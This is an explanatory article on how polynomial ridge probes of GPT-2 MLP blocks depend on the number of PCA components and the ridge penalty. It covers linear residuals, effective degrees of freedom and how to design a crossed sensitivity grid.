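# How robust are probes of transformer MLP blocks to the number of PCA components and the ridge penalty?

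## What is being measured when an MLP block is probed through its linear residual?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and then the feed-forward part, called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, transforms the vector at each position separately into another of the same length. MLP blocks hold roughly two-thirds of each layer's parameters, and researchers still disagree about what kind of computation those parameters perform.

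One way to study an MLP block is to fit simpler functions to it. The analyst records the block's inputs and outputs, finds the linear map that best predicts the output from the input, subtracts that prediction, and tests whether a second model can predict what remains, the linear residual. The second model is usually given a compressed version of the input and is usually fitted with a penalty on large coefficients. The analyst chooses the amount of compression and the strength of the penalty, and a result that held for only one such choice would reflect the fit rather than the block.

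### The block, and two meanings of "residual"

GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a common test case. Its vectors have 768 coordinates. The MLP block multiplies the input by a matrix to get 3,072 hidden values, the "neurons", passes each of them through a fixed curve, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768:

MLP(x) = W_out · GELU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

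The curve, GELU, is the block's only nonlinear step. It is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the identity for strongly positive ones. Without it, as Balogh (2026) notes in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, the two matrices collapse into a single map Ax + b, with A = W_out W_in. (The constant b makes this map affine, but in this literature "linear" covers both.) The full block has about 4.7 million parameters and the single map about 0.6 million. How far a trained block departs from a linear map has to be measured, since a neuron whose inputs nearly always fall on one side of the bend contributes an almost linear term.

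The word "residual" has two unrelated uses here. The residual stream is a running sum. Each attention block and each MLP block takes the stream as input and adds its output back. The linear residual, written δ, is a regression residual, the part of an MLP block's output that the best linear prediction misses. A block with a tiny δ can still add a lot to the residual stream.

"MLP probing" is also ambiguous. In most interpretability work, a probe is a model that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, and an MLP probe is a probe that is itself a small neural network. In the method here, the MLP block is instead the object being studied, and the probes are linear and polynomial regressions. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) also distinguishes this method from linear probing, describing the two as close in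 spirit but noting that the method's target is the block's own output, not a downstream label.

### From text to a score

The version of the pipeline most relevant to robustness comes from *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026). Balogh first ran text from WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, through GPT-2 small and recorded the input x and output y of each MLP block at every token position.

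Balogh describes the block's input as the residual stream after attention. In GPT-2, however, layer normalisation rescales the stream before it enters the MLP block, so a recording hook on the block itself would capture the rescaled vector. Balogh explicitly uses the rescaled vector in the companion paper on compression. The choice matters because layer normalisation is nonlinear (it divides each vector by its own spread), so a fit from the raw stream would attribute some of that nonlinearity to the block.

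Next comes the linear fit. Least squares picks the matrix W and constant b that minimise the total squared error of y = Wx + b over the recorded tokens, and the linear residual is then

δ = y − Wx − b

The linear share, which Whipp calls linear recoverability, is the fraction of output variance that Wx + b explains on new tokens. On the fitting data, least squares leaves the residual δ with a mean of zero and no correlation with any coordinate of x, so a second linear model could not predict any of it. Any gain from a second model must therefore come from nonlinear terms.

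In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) split the residual of any linear regression into nonlinearity, which is a function of the inputs, and noise, which is not. An MLP block always gives the same output for the same input, so its δ has no noise part. In principle, a flexible enough model could predict δ perfectly, given enough data and the whole of x. When a second model predicts δ imperfectly, the cause is the form of that model, the amount of data, or the information lost in compression.

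The compression step is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the input vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping the first k directions turns each 768-coordinate input into a vector z of k numbers. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the successive directions, then

retained variance = (λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ₇₆₈)

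Balogh kept k = 50 principal components, which retained more than 95% of the input variance, and also applied PCA to δ. The second model therefore predicts the leading directions of δ rather than all 768 of its coordinates.

To let a linear regression capture curvature, the analyst adds polynomial features, that is, products and powers of the compressed inputs. For two components and degree 2 the list is

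φ(z) = (z₁, z₂, z₁², z₁z₂, z₂²)

Any quadratic function of z₁ and z₂ is a linear function of this longer list plus a constant, so ordinary regression can fit it. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) uses the same change of variables. With all cross terms, a degree-3 list grows from 285 features at k = 10 to 23,425 at k = 50 and 176,850 at k = 100. Balogh went up to degree 7, where a full list on 50 components would have about 264 million features and a list of pure powers, without cross terms, would have only 350. The published description of the method does not specify which terms were included. This matters because, without cross terms, the second model cannot represent an interaction between two components.

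With that many features, plain least squares would fit accidents of the sample. Ridge regression discourages this by charging for large coefficients. It picks the coefficient matrix B that minimises

Σ ‖δ − Bφ(z)‖² + α‖B‖²

where the sum runs over tokens and α is the ridge penalty. At α = 0 this is least squares; as α grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero. Balogh's default was α = 1. (The companion paper also puts a small ridge penalty, 0.01, on the first, linear fit. That is a separate setting from α.)

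Finally the analyst scores the fit on tokens that played no part in it. Balogh fitted on 70% of tokens and tested on the other 30%. The score is the held-out R²:

R² = 1 − Σ ‖δ − δ̂‖² / Σ ‖δ − δ̄‖²

Here δ̂ is the prediction and δ̄ is the mean. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the mean for every token scores 0. An overfitted model can do worse than the mean, which makes R² negative. The denominator pools all coordinates, so coordinates with large variance dominate the result.

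This R² is the fraction of variance explained in δ, not in y. If the linear map explains 90% of a block's output variance and the second model scores 0.5 on the whole of δ, the two together explain 95%. Other work reports the gain on the scale of y. Whipp, for instance, holds the optimal linear map fixed, trains a small layer of pairwise products on top of it by gradient descent, and reports the rise in total R². That design has a rank (16, the number of products allowed) and a stopping rule instead of k and α, and a sceptic could also ask how robust the results are to those choices.

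### Why the linear share depends on the inputs

It is tempting to read the linear share as a property of the block alone, like its parameter count. A one-variable example shows why that is wrong. Take the function y = x², and let x follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The least-squares slope is the covariance of x² and x divided by the variance of x, which works out to 2μ. The line then explains a variance of 4μ² out of a total of 4μ² + 2, so

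linear share = 4μ² / (4μ² + 2)

| Mean of x (μ) | Slope of best line | Variance the line explains | Variance of δ | Linear share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 0.95 |

The function is the same in every row. When the inputs are centered on 0, the parabola is symmetric around them and a linear fit explains none of the variance. When they are centered on 3, they lie on one arm of the parabola, where it is nearly straight, and the linear share is 0.95. In both cases the remainder is δ = (x − μ)² − 1, which has a variance of 2 and which a second model with a quadratic term would predict exactly. The second fit is necessary because you can't tell from the linear share whether the remainder has a simple form.

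The share depends on the spread of the inputs as well as their centre, because almost any smooth function is close to linear over a narrow enough range. For a standard deviation σ, the share is 2μ² / (2μ² + σ²). With μ = 1, it is 0.995 when σ = 0.1 and 0.18 when σ = 3.

Buja and colleagues state that the best linear fit depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the underlying function is nonlinear. They add that two samples from the same population will give different lines even without noise, because each sample covers the curve a little differently. For an MLP block, Belrose and Rigg derive the best linear fit for normally distributed inputs, in which each neuron contributes in proportion to the average slope of its activation function over those inputs. A GELU neuron that mostly receives strongly negative values has an average slope near zero and contributes almost nothing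 to W. On text that makes its inputs positive, the same neuron has a slope near one and contributes fully.

Whipp measured the linear share of all twelve MLP blocks in each of three small models (GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m) on Wikipedia text, then repeated the measurement on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles. The linear share shifted by 0.03 to 0.07 on average and by about 0.20 at most, and the pattern across blocks stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.95 or higher. Whipp concludes that the profile is a property of the model, not the corpus. That seems right for the ranking of blocks, but individual values are less reliable. The eleventh block of GPT-2 has a linear share of 0.67 in Whipp's main survey, 0.74 in a run with about twice as many tokens, and 0.43 under a cross-validation that tests on contiguous stretches of text. The standard deviation between the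 stretches was 0.06, too small to account for the gap.

Larger changes to a layer's inputs degrade the linear fit more. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) replaced whole transformer layers, including attention, with linear maps, one after another. Each replacement changed the inputs to later layers, and over five replacements the R² of the linear fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60. This preprint warrants some caution because one of its tables lists GPT-2 layers numbered up to 31, while the model has only twelve. But the algebra does predict the direction of the effect.

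### Why anyone asks

The practical motive is compression, since a linear map needs only an eighth of the parameters of the GPT-2 MLP block it replaces. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* measures how much this replacement raises perplexity, a standard gauge of how badly a model predicts the next token. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing one block raised perplexity by 1.6% in the best case and by 12.3% for the last layer. In Pythia-2.8B, a model from another family, replacing the first layer's block raised it by 513%. Finding a simple form for what the linear map misses would also help with compression, because a layer that is linear in some fixed features of its input can be multiplied into the weight matrix that follows it, as *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) explains.

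The linear share only roughly predicts how much perplexity rises when the linear map replaces a block. Whipp found that the first block of llama-160m has a linear share of 0.96, yet replacing it with the linear map raised the model's perplexity by 76 points, from about 41. Early layers feed all the layers after them, and those later layers can depend on the few per cent of variance that the map misses.

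The other motive is interpretation, since researchers have good tools for interpreting linear and quadratic functions. Belrose and Rigg approximated a small handwritten-digit classifier with a quadratic that explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs. They could then display the quadratic's main directions as images in which a digit is visible. If the MLP blocks of language models were "linear plus a bit of curvature", the same tools might apply to them. But the experiment used a network with a single hidden layer and simple images, so it shows little more than that the approach can work.

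Balogh argues for the opposite view in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*. The polynomials there predicted very little of δ in GPT-2 small, and Balogh takes their failure as support for the view that the neurons behave like switches that control which tokens get nonlinear processing. The firing patterns of individual neurons also support this view. But a failed fit is less reliable evidence than a successful one, because a high R² on held-out tokens is hard to get by accident, while a low R² can mean either that δ has no low-degree polynomial form or that the regression was badly set up.

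### Why k and α come first

When a probe scores low, the number of PCA components and the ridge penalty are obvious possible causes, because either can lower the score regardless of what the block computes.

PCA ranks directions by how much the inputs vary along them, which need not match how much δ depends on them. If a low-variance direction drives the nonlinearity, a small number of components k discards it, and that part of δ becomes noise to the second model. Retaining 95% of the variance does not guarantee that such directions are kept. When Salfati projected the activations in the middle layers of GPT-2 onto the 8 directions that held about 95% of their variance, perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441; with 256 directions and about 99.9% of the variance, it was still 145. That experiment damaged a running model and did not fit a regression to δ, so it doesn't estimate how much signal a polynomial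 probe would lose, but it does show that low-variance directions can carry information the network uses. Raising k restores those directions but also increases the number of polynomial features, which makes overfitting more likely when the number of tokens is fixed.

The penalty α can also be too large or too small. If it is too large, the regression suppresses real patterns along with chance ones, and its predictions move towards the mean. If it is too small, the regression memorises its training tokens and predicts poorly on new ones. The right α depends on the number of features, and therefore on k, which is a reason to vary the two together.

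GPT-2 does not determine the number of PCA components, k, or the ridge penalty, α, so another analyst could reasonably have chosen 20 and 10 instead of 50 and 1. Changing them requires rerunning only the compression and the last regression, because the recorded activations, the linear fit and δ stay the same. Balogh tried four values of k, from 10 to 100, and four of α, from 0.1 to 100, and the score barely changed.

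## What do the number of PCA components and the ridge penalty do to a fit?

Similar scores across a grid of settings are evidence of robustness only if the settings produce different fits. Ridge regressions with α = 1 and α = 100, for example, can be almost identical. We can use the algebra of PCA and ridge to work out how much two fits will differ before running a sweep.

### One direction at a time

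Let X be the matrix of inputs, with one row per token and one column per feature, after subtracting each column's mean. The singular value decomposition factors it as

X = U S Vᵀ

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are the principal directions that PCA finds. The diagonal of S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and the variance of the n rows along v_j is s_j²/n. The column u_j of U lists each token's coordinate along v_j, rescaled so that the column has unit length.

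Now take one coordinate y of the target and write the regression's coefficients as a sum of c_j v_j. Because the directions are at right angles, the ridge objective splits into a separate problem for each one, which is to choose the c_j that minimises

(s_j c_j − u_jᵀy)² + α c_j²

Setting the derivative to zero gives c_j = s_j u_jᵀy / (s_j² + α). Least squares, where α = 0, gives u_jᵀy / s_j. Ridge therefore multiplies the least-squares coefficient in direction j by

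s_j² / (s_j² + α)

Hoerl and Kennard (1970) derive the same factor in *Ridge Regression*, where k denotes the penalty rather than the number of components. The factor is close to 1 when s_j² is much larger than α, one half when the two are equal, and close to 0 when s_j² is much smaller than α.

PCA regression uses a factor of 1 for the first k directions and 0 for the rest. *Principal Component Regression Dominates all Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression* (Kim, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats PCA regression and ridge as filters that weight each direction based on its variance. As variance increases, the weight jumps from 0 to 1 for PCA and rises smoothly for ridge. Neither filter uses the target, so every coordinate of δ gets the same weights.

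Both methods suppress low-variance directions because the data determine the coefficients there poorly. If the target contains noise of variance σ², the least-squares coefficient along v_j has variance σ²/s_j², which grows without bound as s_j approaches zero. Hastie (2020) introduces ridge as a remedy for ill-conditioned data, meaning data with a large condition number (the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest). Balogh gives condition numbers of 10⁷ to 10⁸ as typical of transformer activations.

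In the probe of δ, the number of components k and the penalty α act on different matrices. PCA keeps the top k principal directions of the block's input, and the analyst builds polynomial features from the k scores. The penalty α acts on the matrix of these features, so the s_j in the ridge factor are that matrix's singular values.

### Effective degrees of freedom

Adding up the ridge factors gives the number of directions that the fit in effect uses:

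df(α) = Σ s_j² / (s_j² + α)

Penn State's course page *Ridge Regression* equivalently defines df(α) as the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix that turns observed targets into fitted values. Each diagonal entry is the amount by which a row's fitted value moves when its own target moves by one unit. The sum equals the number of features at α = 0 (if none is redundant) and falls towards 0 as α grows. For PCA regression the sum is k, so the number of components and the ridge penalty can be compared on the same scale.

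Suppose there are 10,000 rows and three directions with variances 100, 1 and 0.01. The squared singular values are then 1,000,000, 10,000 and 100.

| α | Factor, variance 100 | Factor, variance 1 | Factor, variance 0.01 | Effective degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.50 |

Raising the ridge penalty α from 1 to 100 reduces the effective number of directions in the fit by 0.5, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the weakest direction. Raising α from 100 to 10,000 reduces the effective number by about 1 more.

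*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) plots ridge coefficients against the effective degrees of freedom instead of the penalty. In its example, a prostate cancer dataset with eight predictors, cross-validation selects 5.0 effective degrees of freedom. A reader can interpret "5 out of 8" without knowing the sample size or the units of the predictors, which is not true of the penalty.

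### Truncating or shrinking

Ridge looks like the safer of the two methods because it never discards a direction outright. The theory favours truncation, though in a limited sense. Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, matched the two by letting PCA regression keep exactly those directions whose variance is at least α/n. They compared the expected excess error, or risk, which is a sum over directions:

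risk = Σ [ (σ²/n) f_j² + (1 − f_j)² λ_j β_j² ]

Here f_j is the factor, λ_j the variance along the direction, β_j the true coefficient and σ² the noise variance. The first term is the error from fitting noise, and the second is the error from suppressing signal. In every direction that PCA keeps, the ridge factor is at least one half, so ridge's error from noise there is at least a quarter of PCA's. In every direction that PCA drops, the ridge factor is below one half, so ridge's error from suppressed signal there is at least a quarter of PCA's. The risk of PCA regression is therefore at most four times that of ridge.

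The reverse does not hold. In the paper's counterexample, one strong direction carries all the signal and many weaker ones carry only noise. A ridge penalty large enough to suppress the noise also shrinks the signal. When the example has 1,001 directions and the first has ten times the variance of each of the others, ridge has more than ten times the risk of PCA regression at every penalty.

*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) calls this the first dominance result for linear regression and notes that it assumes a fixed design, in which the inputs are given and only the noise is random. Kim and colleagues proved a version for random, normally distributed inputs. The error of well-tuned PCA regression is at most a constant multiple of the error of any filter whose weights never fall as variance rises. Ridge is one such filter, and on some problems PCA regression's error is smaller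 than ridge's by a factor that grows with the square root of the sample size.

Older lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, by contrast, say that ridge predictions are usually more accurate than PCA's. Both views can be right, because PCA's risk on ordinary data can be well above ridge's and still be within a factor of four of it. When Dhillon and colleagues ran both methods on simulated data and two real datasets, PCA's risk was always less than four times ridge's and often lower than ridge's.

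Neither theorem covers a polynomial probe of δ. Both assume that the target is a linear function of the features plus random noise, and the theorem for random inputs also assumes a tuned cutoff, whereas k = 50 is a convention. But the counterexample shows that there may be no value of α that reproduces the effect of a good k, so sweeping α alone can't replace sweeping both.

### The scale of α

Because s_j² is n times the variance, the ridge factor can also be written as

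variance / (variance + α/n)

The effect of α therefore depends on its size relative to the number of rows. With 70,000 rows and a feature of unit variance, α = 100 multiplies the coefficient by 70,000/70,100, which shrinks it by about 0.14%. With 700 rows, the same α shrinks it by 12.5%.

This holds when the loss is a sum over rows, as it is in scikit-learn's *Ridge*, whose default is α = 1, the same as Balogh's. Other papers use different conventions. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) writes the penalty as nλ, so that a given λ has the same effect at any sample size, and α = 100 on 70,000 rows becomes λ = 0.0014. Dhillon and colleagues state their objective as a sum over rows but solve it as if it were an average. This doesn't affect their theorem, but a penalty copied from one formula to the other would be off by a factor of n. Gao, Zhu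 and colleagues (2026) average the loss over examples in *RAPTOR*, a method for training label probes. When they refit on a larger sample, they reduce λ in proportion to keep the total penalty fixed.

The units of the features also matter. Multiplying a feature by 10 multiplies its s² by 100, so the penalty shrinks its contribution to the fit far less. Hoerl and Kennard dealt with this by putting their predictors in correlation form, where each column has a sum of squares of 1. On that scale, a penalty of 1 halves the coefficient of a predictor that is uncorrelated with the others, so the range they explored, from 0 to 1, is wide. With 70,000 rows of unit variance and a summed loss, the same halving requires α = 70,000.

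Polynomial features exaggerate differences in scale between components. If a PCA score is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, its cube has variance 15σ⁶. For a strong component with σ = 10, that variance is 15 million, and a penalty between 0.1 and 100 has no visible effect on the cube. For a weak component with σ = 0.1, the variance is 0.000015, which over 70,000 rows gives an s² of about 1. If that cube is the only feature, its coefficient shrinks by half at α = 1 and by 99% at α = 100. Increasing α in a sweep on raw scores can therefore remove most of the curvature fitted to the weak components while leaving the leading ones almost unchanged.

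Standardising the scores (dividing each by its standard deviation) removes this imbalance. All the linear terms then have unit variance, and ridge would shrink them equally if they were the only terms in the fit. The number of components, k, then determines which directions the fit uses. With 70,000 rows, penalties up to 100 hardly affect any single feature, but they can still suppress combinations of correlated features, such as z and z³, which have a correlation of 0.77 when z is normal. The drawback of standardising is that it puts a component with a thousandth of the first component's variance on the same scale as the first.

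Standardising the original coordinates before PCA changes the principal directions, while standardising the PCA scores afterwards changes only the weights of those directions. Gao and colleagues standardise the original coordinates so that a few with high variance do not dominate the tuning of the penalty. Balogh does not mention standardised scores when describing the method, so α = 100 could be a strong penalty on part of the polynomial or a negligible one on nearly all of it.

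### How k sets the size of the polynomial

A full polynomial of degree d in k variables, counting the constant, has

(k + d)! / (k! d!)

terms. A polynomial that contains only powers of single coordinates has kd + 1. For a cubic the two diverge quickly:

| k | Full cubic | Powers only | Rows per term of the full cubic, at 70,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 286 | 31 | 245 |
| 20 | 1,771 | 61 | 40 |
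| 50 | 23,426 | 151 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 176,851 | 301 | 0.4 |

Most of the growth comes from products of three different components, which make up 19,600 of the 23,426 terms at k = 50. Moving from k = 10 to k = 100 multiplies the number of coefficients by about 600 if the regression includes all the cross terms, and by about ten if it includes only powers.

A powers-only polynomial is a sum of curves, one per component, so it can't represent interactions between components. The size of the resulting error depends on the choice of axes. For example, z₁z₂ = ((z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²)/4, so this product becomes a difference of squares if the axes are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. PCA chooses its axes by variance, and they need not line up with the neurons' input weight vectors.

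A fit that uses only powers of individual components can miss most of a neuron's curved part. For example, a neuron's input might be an equally weighted sum of 50 independent standard normal components, with a curved part equal to the square of that input. Expanding the square gives 50 pure squares and 1,225 cross terms. The pure squares account for only 2% of the variance, so a powers-only fit would score 0.02 on a function that a full quadratic fits perfectly. No choice of α, or of k large enough to include all 50 components, would raise that score.

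The same k also retains different shares of the input variance in different models. According to Balogh's paper on compression, 50 components retain over 95% of the variance in GPT-2 small but only 37% to 61% at three layers of GPT-2 Medium.

### When terms outnumber rows

The full cubic in the bottom row of the table has two and a half times as many terms as the data have rows. Least squares therefore has infinitely many solutions. Unless some rows are redundant, these solutions fit every training target exactly, so the training R² is 1 whatever the block computes. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* notes that any positive penalty makes the solution unique. As α approaches zero, that solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. The effective degrees of freedom can't exceed the number of rows, because the feature matrix can't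 have more non-zero singular values than rows.

The usual ridge formula requires a square matrix with one row per term, which takes about 250 gigabytes in double precision for the 176,851 terms of a full cubic in 100 components. When terms outnumber tokens, an equivalent formula with one row per token takes less memory, about 39 gigabytes for 70,000 tokens. Balogh's sweep included k = 100 on a sample of 100,000 tokens, of which a 70% split leaves 70,000 for fitting. If its cubics had all their cross terms, the fits at k = 100 had more terms than tokens, and the penalty alone determined which of the many exact fits the regression approached. If they had only powers, the regression had more than 200 tokens per term even at k = 100, and overfitting was a minor concern.

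### How the two settings hide each other's effects

In the three-direction example with α = 10,000, raising k from 2 to 3 increases the effective degrees of freedom only from 1.49 to 1.50, because the penalty has already suppressed the third direction. At α = 1, the same step increases them from 2.00 to 2.99. At k = 1, raising α from 1 to 10,000 changes almost nothing, because the one remaining direction is too strong for the penalty to shrink it much. Results can therefore be flat along a row or column of a grid over k and α because the other setting has already removed or suppressed the directions whose contribution would have changed.

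In a polynomial fit, the best penalty α also tends to rise with k, because each extra feature can fit some noise, which here means the part of δ that the chosen features cannot express. A grid that brackets the best α at k = 10 may therefore stop well below the best α at k = 100.

Hoerl and Kennard proved that as the ridge penalty rises, the variance of the coefficients falls and their squared bias grows. Near zero, the variance falls steeply while the bias barely changes, so some positive penalty always gives a lower expected squared error in the coefficients than least squares. Past the best penalty, the added bias outweighs the reduction in variance, and the error rises again. Prediction error usually has the same U shape, so an overfitted and an underfitted regression can have identical held-out scores.

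We can use the risk formula to quantify this for a dataset with 70,000 rows and 7,000 uncorrelated features of unit variance. The features truly explain 10% of the target's variance, and the rest of that variance behaves as noise.

| α | Ridge factor | Training R² | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 63,000 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1,260,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

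The held-out column assumes new noise on the same inputs; on new inputs, the unpenalised fit would score about zero. Penalties of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 all give a score of 0.01. The best penalty is 630 times the largest of these and scores five times as high, but that is still only half of what the features could explain with unlimited data.

Too small a k and too large a k can likewise give equal held-out scores. In either case, comparing the held-out score with the training score distinguishes overfitting from underfitting. An overfitted regression scores much higher on its training rows than on held-out ones (0.19 against 0.01 in the table), while an underfitted one scores badly on both. Balogh made this comparison when fitting polynomials to function words grouped into 2 to 16 clusters. Training R² rose with the number of clusters while held-out R² stayed negative, which Balogh rightly read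 as overfitting.

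## How is a sensitivity analysis over both settings designed?

A sweep over k and α takes little compute, but it is easy to design one that shows no sensitivity whether or not the probe is sensitive to these settings. The protocol below aims to prevent this. Its example numbers are for a polynomial probe of δ in GPT-2 small, with 768 input coordinates and 70,000 training tokens.

### Fix the claim and the tolerance first

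"Robust to k and α" can mean that no reasonable setting gives a high score, which depends only on the highest score on the grid. It can also mean that all reasonable settings give nearly the same score, which depends on the range. Scores ranging from −0.30 to 0.05 are consistent with "no cubic explains more than 10% of δ" but not with "k and α make no difference". The analyst should write down the claim and the number that would refute it before running any fits.

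The tolerance can be absolute or relative. A change in R² from 0.03 to 0.05 is an absolute change of 0.02 and a relative change of 67%. An absolute tolerance suits the question of whether a polynomial could replace δ, because explaining another 2% of the variance would hardly help. A relative tolerance suits comparisons between layers, where one layer might have twice as much polynomial structure as another, but it is unreliable near zero, and held-out R² is often near zero or negative. A sensible default is to set an absolute tolerance, such as 0.02, and report the relative change as well.

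Two cells count as equal only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies inside the tolerance. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough, because a small, noisy experiment will often produce one even when the cells differ by more than the tolerance.

The tolerance should also apply only to settings that a competent analyst might have chosen. A good grid includes settings extreme enough to ruin the fit, so the results will always vary widely across the whole grid. The settings outside the chosen region are there only to check that k and α affect the results. The analyst marks off this region in advance because, as Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) point out in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, analysts may adjust the input ranges until the output is convenient.

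### Choosing the values of k

The grid should include the full dimension, k = 768. At that setting PCA only rotates the inputs and discards nothing, so a low score cannot be due to discarded directions.

A full cubic polynomial in 768 variables has about 76 million terms, which makes it hard to fit directly. A full quadratic has 296,065. A cubic with only powers of single variables has 2,305 and is easy to fit, but it omits interactions. The full cubic can still be fitted with the version of the ridge formula that has one row per token, which needs only the inner products between tokens' feature lists. The expression (1 + z·z′)³ gives such inner products directly from the compressed inputs z and z′, without building the lists. With 20,000 tokens, the resulting matrix takes 3.2 gigabytes. This shortcut multiplies the terms by fixed constants, so the same α has a different effect than it does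 with an explicit list, and the two versions should be matched on effective degrees of freedom.

Between the extremes, the number of PCA components, k, can roughly double at each step: 10, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 768. Choosing k by equal steps in retained variance would put most values of k at the low end, since a few directions can hold most of the variance.

### Choosing the values of α

The effect of a given ridge penalty α depends on the scale of the features and the number of rows, so α shouldn't be chosen just because it is a round number. Rokem and Kay (2020), in *Fractional ridge regression*, point out that penalties in the wrong range waste computation because they yield either over-shrunk solutions or near-copies of the unpenalised one. In a robustness check, a near-copy is also misleading, because it counts as confirmation even though the penalty barely changed the fit.

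The remedy is to choose the effective degrees of freedom and solve for α:

1. For each k, build the feature matrix on the training rows and compute its squared singular values s_j².
2. Set targets, for instance 99%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 1% of the maximum degrees of freedom.
3. For each target, find the α at which df(α) equals it. Because df(α) falls steadily as α rises, repeated halving of the search interval will find the value.

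For 70,000 rows of uncorrelated features with unit variance, the last four targets correspond to ridge penalties of about 7,800, 70,000, 630,000 and 6.9 million, all far above 100. Real polynomial features are correlated and unequal in scale, so their penalties will differ from these and will vary with k.

Rokem and Kay's software shows how wide the search has to be. It tries penalties from a thousandth of the smallest squared singular value to a thousand times the largest, with five values per factor of ten. Whipp measured a ratio of about 3 × 10⁷ between the largest and smallest variances in GPT-2's MLP inputs, which implies nearly 70 candidates for the linear terms alone. Each candidate is cheap once the singular values are known. (Rokem and Kay themselves index the penalty by how much it shortens the coefficient vector. That measure depends on the target, so it would assign a different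 α to each coordinate of δ, whereas the degrees of freedom depend only on the features.)

Papers often test a narrow grid as a side check. For example, *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) repeats its main comparison with ridge regression at α = 0.1 and α = 1. The conclusion holds at both, but without the degrees of freedom, a reader can't tell whether the two penalties produced meaningfully different fits.

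The ranges of k (the number of PCA components) and α (the ridge penalty) should extend until the held-out score visibly falls or there are no more values to test. A positive score must drop to zero at large α, but it falls at small α only if the polynomial overfits, and at small k only if the fit loses directions it was using. If the held-out score is near zero everywhere, a drop would be hard to see, so the training R² is a better sign of whether the settings are changing the fit.

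### Crossing the two settings

Many sensitivity analyses vary one factor at a time around a central setting. Saltelli and colleagues show that with ten factors, this approach leaves over 99.75% of the space unexplored. With two factors it misses far less, but it still misses the corners of the grid, where k and α interact. The scores below are invented to illustrate the problem.

| | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
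|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| k = 50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| k = 200 | −0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The full grid contains a severe overfit in one corner and the best score in another. An analyst who starts from the middle cell and changes one setting at a time never tests either corner, gets 0.04 in all five cells, and concludes that neither setting matters.

A crossed grid also lets the analyst divide the variation by source. In this grid, differences between row averages account for 23% of the variance across the nine cells, differences between column averages account for 25%, and particular combinations of k and α account for the remaining 52%. Saltelli and colleagues reserve the term "sensitivity analysis" for this kind of apportioning, and call a description of how much the output varies an "uncertainty analysis". The shares depend on which cells the grid includes,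 so they are useful only when reported with the grid.

Computation time is no reason to omit combinations of extreme k and α, since one decomposition of the feature matrix can be reused for every α at a given k. A grid of seven values of k and six of α has 42 cells but needs only seven decompositions. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tried three reduced values of k and, separately, four penalties at full dimension, for a total of seven regressions. Crossing the same values, including full dimension, would have required sixteen. Balogh's grid for GPT-2 is fully crossed.

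### Sensitivity analysis is not tuning

Tuning, by contrast, uses the same grid to choose the best cell. The highest score on a grid is biased upwards because it is partly due to luck. If 30 independent cells each had a true score of zero and a standard error of 0.005, the highest score would average about 0.01. Neighbouring cells are strongly correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gives a similar warning about label probes. The analysis compares the probe's best result across 29 layers with the best of four baselines, so the probe's margin would be slightly positive even with no signal.

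Nested cross-validation removes the bias. The analyst divides the documents into outer folds and holds out each one in turn. Each time, the analyst picks the best cell by cross-validation within the remaining documents, refits it on all of them, and scores it once on the held-out fold. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) used this procedure in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* to predict brain recordings from language-model activations. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) describes a simpler procedure, in which a grid search picks the ridge penalty that does best across five folds and the score is then computed with the same five-fold scheme. With only the penalty to choose, the bias is probably slight, but it favours a positive result.

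A sensitivity analysis doesn't select a setting, so it doesn't need nested cross-validation. It should report the score for every combination of PCA component count and ridge penalty, and not present the best score as the result, because picking the highest score overstates performance. This bias is harmless only when the claim is that the probe fails. If even the best score falls below the threshold, an unbiased estimate for that combination would be even lower.

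### Fitting every step on the training rows

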